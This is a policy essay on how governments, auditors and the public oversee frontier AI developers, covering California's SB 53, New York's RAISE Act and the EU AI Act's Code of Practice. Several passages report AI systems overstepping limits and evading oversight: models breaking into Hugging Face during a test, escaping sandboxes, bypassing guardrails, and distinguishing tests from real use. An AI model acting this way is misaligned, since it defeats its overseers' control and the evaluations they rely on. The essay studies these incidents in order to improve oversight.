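# Government scrutiny, outside auditing and public transparency in the oversight of frontier AI developers

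## Why outsiders know little about frontier AI development

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. To train a model, a developer runs a vast body of text and other data through a program and adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the output becomes useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 governments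 and international bodies helped guide. Because of this cost, hardly anyone outside the companies can repeat the work to check it.

Oversight of frontier AI developers means any arrangement that lets outsiders learn what these companies are building and how safely, and act on what they learn. It may take the form of public disclosure, confidential reporting to a regulator or agency, pre-release evaluation, in which someone outside the company tests a model before customers can use it, or legal protection for employees who speak out.

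The main worry behind such arrangements is catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or very large damage from a model's misuse, theft or loss of control. Each law sets its own threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's SB 53, which covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if it involves the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

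All of this can happen before a product launch. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the filters and monitoring that surround the public version. Internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work, can begin long before release. It includes automated AI research, in which models do the research and engineering that produce better models, so a fault in one model may affect its successors. A developer can also lose control of a model during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributed the break-in to unreleased models and quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A rule that takes effect only at release comes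 too late for any of these cases.

### What a company knows and what others can see

A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during training, how the model did on internal tests and how secure its weights are. It also has models that nobody outside the company has used, which Bengio and colleagues note are more capable than the public ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists four kinds of information outsiders would need about such models: their capabilities, their use, their safeguards and the company's rules for governing them.

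Most of what the public learns comes from two documents the company writes. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its abilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework sets out which dangers the company tests for, the thresholds it uses, and what it will do when a model reaches one. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain rare.

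*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much companies publish. It scored 13 companies out of 100 and found an average of just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from new scoring criteria and from newly included companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But OpenAI and Meta, which were in both editions, also fell, by 14 and 29 points respectively. The index also covers topics that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as energy use, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company is hiding dangers. Its findings on testing are more relevant. Companies publish many test results, but usually with too little detail about their methods for anyone to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model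 scored well because it is capable or because it had already seen the questions.

Near misses are even harder for outsiders to see. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, September 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped from sealed test environments or done something similar. Many of these episodes were still unknown to the public. The sources were anonymous, some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most episodes had caused no known harm. Still, published rates reveal little without the number of test runs. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reported attempted escapes in 1.5% of one set of deliberately adversarial runs. Mills's sources said companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even small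 percentages can add up to thousands of events. Few of these would legally count as safety incidents, which are events such as loss of control, theft of a model or serious harm that a developer may have to report.

Outsiders can see little of a frontier AI developer's work without the company's help. The public can use released models and read what the company chooses, or is required, to publish. A government with no law or agreement to rely on has the same access, though it can have weapons or cyber specialists test the public model. Auditors have no better access of their own, but they need non-public information for a third-party audit, in which an independent body checks whether a developer's safety claims are true and its practices meet a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that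 uses such information. Some developers have begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, but this access depends on the developer's agreement.

Securities law is another way for outsiders to get information about AI developers, at least those that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic now does. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, complained that private AI firms disclose less about their finances and operations than listed ones, and proposed that listed companies report AI incidents promptly, as they already report serious cyberattacks. Their test for disclosure is whether an investor would care, so a near miss that cost the company nothing might never be reported.

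Even full access would leave gaps in what outsiders know, because the companies themselves do not fully know what their models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected in the developer's own evaluations. An overseer who only reads the company's files would miss it too.

### Five powers of an overseer

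What an overseer can do about all this depends on which of five powers it has:

- **To read:** to obtain test results, incident records and other documents that the company has not published.
- **To test:** to run its own experiments on a model, ideally before release.
- **To publish:** to tell the public what it has found, whether or not the company agrees.
- **To order a change:** to require a safeguard, a delay or a withdrawal. Licensing, a rule that nobody may release (or even train) a model without official approval, is the strongest version.
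- **To punish:** to impose a fine or other penalty on a company that breaks a rule or lies.

An overseer can have some of these without the others. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got access in April 2026 to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises a report in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, complained that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no link to regulatory action. Had the testers judged Mythos too dangerous for anyone to use, they could have warned people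 but could not have ordered anyone to act. An agency that had also agreed with the company to keep its findings secret would be weaker still, because only the company and the government would learn the results.

### The case for disclosure, and its limits

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for starting with access to information and extending that access to the public. Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to lead the study after he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, in September 2024. The report addresses a dilemma that Bengio's group had described, in which legislators may write useless rules if they act on thin evidence but may act too late if they wait for proof. It recommends beginning with rules that produce evidence. If companies must publish their risk assessments and safeguards, outsiders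 can compare and check them. Legislators can then see whether current practice leaves too much risk, and write a narrower rule to address it. Reports of harm after release would provide further evidence.

Bommasani and colleagues use historical cases to show what can happen when companies keep what they know from the public. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one mild line on each packet, and stronger state measures were blocked by preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

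These cases are good evidence that a company with inside knowledge of a risk may hide it, but weaker evidence that disclosure would have brought timely rules. Independent, public studies had linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and regulators still moved slowly. The report partly acknowledges this, calling transparency insufficient and recommending outside verification and legal protection for independent researchers. Companies' terms of service often forbid these researchers to test models for safety flaws. I think time is the bigger difficulty for any plan that gathers evidence first. Models improve from month to month and major laws take years, so such a plan works only if the warnings arrive well before a catastrophe.

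Nobody in this debate proposes publishing everything. Training methods are trade secrets that a rival could copy. A detailed account of how a company protects its weights would help a thief, and a precise record of how a model assisted with a pathogen or a software exploit could serve as instructions. Collecting and reporting the information also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues answer most of these concerns by suggesting that facts competitors already know can be published with little harm, sensitive ones can go to the government, and specific flaws can go first to whoever can fix them. They also note that companies already produce much of the material for their own use. Their answer is weakest when the finding itself is dangerous, since even a short warning may tell an attacker where to look.

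Leaving oversight entirely to a government has its own problems. Many governments lack the technical knowledge to police AI. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address general-purpose models. An overseer can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees or the politicians above it. The US Commerce Department's testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI and is now CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it will be industry's "primary point of contact" in government and work through voluntary agreements. This does not prove capture, but an agency that needs companies' consent has a reason to avoid offending them. A government can also abuse the information and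 powers it is given. If it alone knows of a model's hacking ability, it can keep that ability for its own spies, and if it can block releases, it can punish a company for criticising it. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

### Different facts for different recipients

An early paper by Kolt and colleagues proposed avoiding these dangers by sorting information according to who should receive it. Kolt, the lead author, did the work at Google DeepMind.

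| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, computing power, data, training methods, uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents and near misses, dangerous capabilities | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, occasions when procedures failed | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |

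Under the system Kolt and colleagues propose, a developer would receive its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own. Reports to rivals and experts could leave out the company's name, but the government would normally see it. The government bodies receiving the reports would need secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and Kolt and colleagues concede that governments would have to build these up. The proposal also includes some protection from lawsuits, because a company that must hand over every test result may decide to test less.

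Some information does not fit neatly into the table's categories. A technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions, for example, is both a safeguard and a commercially valuable capability, and Kolt and colleagues do not specify exactly where to draw the line. More importantly, the public is not among the table's recipients. Bommasani and colleagues would often put the public first, arguing that citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the earliest to spot a technology's harms and that governments have limited resources. The difference matters most when an agency receives an alarming report and does nothing. In Kolt and colleagues' design, independent experts who had seen the report could press the agency to act, but voters would have no assured way of learning about the problem.

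## California and New York: disclosure to the public

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, directs most disclosure to the public. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A smaller set of reports goes to the state in confidence. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027.

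SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener also wrote and Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a "kill switch" for shutting a model down in an emergency (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, once a year from 2027.

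### What SB 53 requires

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later rounds of training as well as the first. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip in the early 2020s, would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running constantly at that speed would need nearly four months.

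Any such company is a frontier developer. It becomes a *large* frontier developer, with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to check but a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory funded by investors and with no sales could train a very capable model and still avoid most of the law.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the handling of incidents. The company decides what the framework says on each topic, including its thresholds and safeguards, and must then comply with it. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with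 a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore weaken a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and publish the change afterwards.

The framework sets out a developer's ongoing commitments, while a separate transparency report covers each model. Every frontier developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, including basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement. The duty begins when a company makes a model available for others to use, so a model kept inside the company needs no public report. However, large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks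 from internal use.

Those summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. Developers must also report what the law calls critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain any of these reports through the state's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from January 2027 it must produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

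The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

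Only the last of these can give warning before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition until someone died or was injured as a result. Yet theft is the kind of event a government would most want to hear about early, while it could still warn likely targets.

SB 53 also forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to claims about following their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns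 allow, and keep the full text for five years, though no official routinely sees it.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers. Of the five powers, SB 53 gives California's public the power to read developers' disclosures and its Attorney General the power to punish violations, but it gives nobody the power to test a model or order a change.

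### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act close to SB 53.

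The main difference is who oversees developers. New York is creating an office for frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Polk, another law firm, says the office will enforce some provisions and the Attorney General will enforce others. The reporting deadline and penalties below come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which describes the act before the March amendments.

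| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | New office and Attorney General |

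New York's shorter deadline is an improvement, because fifteen days is a long time in a cyberattack. Its office's power to write rules may prove more important. If companies publish frameworks too vague to be useful, the office may be able to demand more detail by regulation, whereas California's legislature will have to pass another law. Illinois has enacted a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

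### How publication could make a model safer

Neither state can block a model's release because its system card is alarming. Publication therefore depends on other people acting on the information, and its supporters expect this to happen in three ways.

Bommasani and colleagues, in the report that SB 53's preamble cites, hoped that disclosure would let the public compare companies. A company that omits a precaution its rivals take has to explain why. But SB 53 sets no common tests or units, so two companies can publish honest results for "cyber risk" that measure different things, and a reader cannot rank them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make.

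The second is pressure from customers and the press. A hospital or a bank might prefer a supplier with better safeguards, and bad publicity can embarrass a company into changing course. This works well for faults that hurt the buyer, such as leaks of the buyer's data, but catastrophic risks fall mostly on other people. A customer gains little by paying more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, and may not be able to judge a developer's claim that its model is safer. Journalists and campaigners have more reason to read the documents closely, but they are few and the documents are long.

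The third route is legal liability for companies that break their own promises. Before SB 53, safety frameworks were voluntary, and a company that ignored its own risked little more than criticism. Now it is illegal for a large developer to violate its framework. The drawback is that precise promises expose a company to more liability than vague ones. If one firm promises to delay any model that crosses a precise threshold, and another promises to "consider appropriate mitigations", only the first has given the Attorney General something to enforce. Comparison and publicity would have to put enough pressure on companies to be precise to outweigh their lawyers' advice to stay vague.

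### The first year

The first public allegation that a developer had broken the promise-keeping rule came within about six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. For a model at that level, the framework called for extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

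OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, lacked that ability. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, backed by its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

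The timing counts against OpenAI, which wrote the framework but published its interpretation of the disputed passage only when it released the model to which the passage applied. The passage's ambiguity may also be a weaker defence than it seems, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but not failures to follow the framework. A court would therefore still have to decide what the framework required. However, outsiders such as the Midas Project cannot settle the question of autonomy, because the evidence consists largely of internal opinion and internal tests that they cannot rerun.

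The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official ruling on who was right was made public at the time. Because both documents were public, a small group with no special access was able to compare them, find an apparent mismatch within days of the release and get a public explanation from one of the world's largest AI companies. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out how little SB 53 requires, describing it as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

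The information companies publish also varies in usefulness. For instance, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex explains that users can choose which websites the model may visit for each project, and warns that internet access can lead to leaked passwords. This helps customers set up the product safely, but it can't be used to decide whether the model needed the extra safeguards.

No independent score can yet show whether SB 53 has made companies more open. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies averaged just under 41 out of 100, came out before the law took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline. Later editions would also need careful reading, because the index gives credit for information that SB 53 does not require, and a company could fully comply with the law and still score badly. A fairer test would compare scores from before and after January 2026 for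 each company subject to the law, using only the items that SB 53 covers.

The law's confidential reporting rules fared worse that year. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The models had escaped control, but under the law's definition, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Wiener said that Newsom should have kept to the original bill.

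### Does a $1 million fine deter?

A company that finds a problem shortly before a release can delay the release or go ahead and risk a fine of up to $1 million for a single violation. A firm with $500 million in annual revenue, the point at which the heavier duties begin, earns about $9.6 million a week. The maximum fine equals about seventeen hours of that revenue, so even a certain fine would cost the firm less than a week without income. If the firm thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying, the expected fine drops to $100,000. For a firm with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue.

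This calculation is illustrative, and it exaggerates the cost of waiting, because revenue is not profit and a firm whose new model is a week late can still sell the old one. For a firm with revenue of $500 million a year, a fine that was certain to be imposed would outweigh the cost of the delay if that cost were less than about a tenth of a week's revenue, which is quite possible. At $20 billion a year, the delay would have to cost less than about 0.3% of a week's revenue. The fine may therefore deter a firm that has just crossed the threshold but do very little to deter the largest firms, whose models are the most dangerous. Fines for several violations would add up, but SB 53 does not specify how to count a violation that continues for weeks.

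The natural reply is that the fine is the least serious consequence of a breach. A company found in breach could also lose contracts, and people it has harmed could use the finding as evidence in their own lawsuits. The state can also sue under other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites unfair-competition and nuisance provisions in its caption. OpenAI's conduct gives the reply some support. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on its Astra model until it could put stronger security controls in place, and that it said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A $1 million fine cannot explain that decision, which probably came from the recent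 embarrassment of the Hugging Face attack or real concern about the model.

However, these larger consequences follow only if someone finds out. A company considering a quiet breach of its framework will weigh how likely outsiders are to notice, and they are often unlikely to notice what happens inside the company. A higher fine would deter breaches somewhat, but a better chance of detection would deter them more, because it makes the fine, the lawsuits and the bad press all more likely.

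### California's proposals of November 2026

After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a firm that sells AI control systems, thought these protections might be necessary. But he warned that they could become a "moat" for established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. His objection is weak while the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would be much stronger if the state extended them to all developers.

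Newsom followed on September 18 with an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. Kuang reports that it asked state agencies how to require a kill switch and outside evaluation, have the safety frameworks independently verified, and widen incident reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on November 18. The announcement is also a political document that repeatedly attacks President Trump. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

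Under the proposals, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting them choose their own. Independent bodies would test and verify models throughout training, development and release. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

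Almost every item supplies something that SB 53 left out. The Midas Project could not check OpenAI's claim about autonomy, but an independent tester with access could. The Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting rules, but a wider definition would cover it. If a published assessment revealed an intolerable danger, SB 53 would let the state fine the company only if it had broken its own rules. The most serious gap is that a company that had followed weak rules would face no penalty, and state standards and a shutdown order would address this.

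The new powers have limits too. A shutdown order works only on computers that the developer controls, so it can't stop the use of weights that a thief has already copied or that a company has released for download. The cap on self-improvement may be easy to avoid if it applies only where no human takes part, because a company could let models do nearly all the research and keep one person to approve the results. Covering all AI companies would put Kimura's small developers under the rules unless the state sets duties in proportion to the danger.

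Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce evidence for later rules. Stronger proposals followed within a year of the law's taking effect, which partly fits that plan, but they responded to break-ins that SB 53 did not require anyone to report. California learned that its law was too weak largely from companies' voluntary disclosures and from the press. The state can use a power to shut down a dangerous model only if it learns of the danger in time, so that power will need a more dependable source of warning.

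## The European Union: confidential reports to a regulator

The European Union gets most of its warnings from reports that the public never sees. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, developers of the most capable models send detailed accounts of each model's dangers and safeguards to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The EU makes less of this information public than California does, but gives its regulator far more power.

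### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and be able to spread widely through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike SB 53, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law.

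In practice, the test depends mostly on computing power. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The ten thousand chips that would take nearly four months to reach California's threshold would reach the EU's in under twelve days. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate models below it that it considers equally powerful.

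Article 55 also requires a company with such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce the systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and intrusion. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and was published in July 2025. Companies do not have to sign the Code, but one that does not sign must still meet these duties and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

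### One model's path through the Code

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in the EU on June 1. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that would apply.

The company first notifies the Commission that it has, or will have, a model above the threshold. Within four weeks of this notice, and by May 18 at the latest, it must approve a safety framework that covers the model. For each main risk, the framework defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the new model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It sends the AI Office the full text of the framework within five business days of approving it.

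The company must then do a full risk assessment covering four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. As in California, the company sets its own standard of acceptable risk, but in the EU it must justify that standard to a regulator.

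The Code also requires outside evaluators to test the model, which CSIS points out the Act itself does not. It suggests that evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days, with access to a version that has the fewest safeguards. A company can skip outside testing only if its model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

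The company must give the AI Office its model report by June 1. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It must also include the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the scoring themselves. The company must describe how it uses the model to develop other models and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report on June 1 and the rest up to 15 business days later.

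The company does not wait for approval before releasing a model, as it would have to under a licensing system. Officials may not receive the report until the day the model is released. If they find a serious problem in the report, people will already be using the model.

Suppose the company discovers that someone has stolen the model's weights. It has five days to tell the AI Office, whereas California would require a report only if the theft had led to death or injury. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It doesn't have to file an incident report for a near miss, but it may have to revise its model report.

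If the model is still among the company's most capable, the company must send an updated model report by December 1, six months after release. It doesn't have to if the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the original safety case, it must do a new assessment before customers get the changed version.

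The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does:

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Model report | Full text, except where national security law requires cuts | Summary of risks and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Outside evaluators' reports | With the model report, where confidentiality agreements allow | Only if published separately |
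| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish |
| Detailed architecture and test records | On request | No duty to publish |

California partly makes up for this secrecy, because Europeans can also read what developers publish under SB 53.

### The Commission's powers

Until August 2026, the Commission could only talk to companies about these duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the Commission now has. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to change its practices, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

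The European Commission has an unusually strong power to evaluate models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for any access that the company's own employees have, including access to the weights. They can also have the company switch off any logging that would show it what they are testing. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. This is close to a power to stop a release, but officials can use it in time only if they know enough about the model.

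Fines back up all of these powers. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) sets the maximum at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines apply to intentional or negligent breaches, and to withholding information or refusing access to a model.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, or about eleven days of turnover. California's $1 million is less than half an hour of revenue for a company of similar size. Even if the company facing the European fine saw only a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine would be €60 million, slightly more than a day's turnover. That could well exceed the cost of a short delay to a release. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum stays at €15 million, so even a laboratory with no sales, which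 would escape most of SB 53, could still be fined up to that amount.

These are maximums, and the Commission may impose much less. It must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of the law taking effect, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

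### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Tech Policy Press. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act in calling for outside evaluation. xAI objected to the parts of the Code it did not sign, especially the copyright rules, which it called overreach. Its partial signature therefore makes little difference to catastrophic risk.

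Meta, which refused to sign the Code, still has the same legal duties as the other companies but has no agreed way to show that it has met them. Christoph notes that the Commission has told companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

### The case for telling only a regulator

Supporters of confidential reporting argue that companies will tell a regulator things they would never publish. The model report supports this, at least on paper, because it includes plans for the next six months and samples from a weapons test, which no company would willingly publish. A regulator can also compare reports from several companies, and may notice that one company has missed a danger the others found.

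Even when reports are confidential, companies have a reason to withhold information, because the office that reads the reports can also start a case against them. The Code tries to reassure companies by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The first evidence suggests that compelling companies to disclose matters at least as much as reassuring them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Euronews' reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their break-ins, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

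The main objection, as with Kolt and colleagues' proposal, is that outsiders cannot check the regulator. If the AI Office takes no action, citizens cannot tell whether it was satisfied or gave in to pressure. Such pressure is likely, since Tech Policy Press reports growing criticism of the EU's digital rules from the Trump administration. The Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the office, can formally alert it to a systemic risk, but its members have signed confidentiality declarations and may not be free to warn the public. Outside researchers are a better check than the panel. The Code obliges companies to give some of them free access to released models, and normally bars companies from delaying publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days. This does not help with incident reports or with models that stay inside the company.

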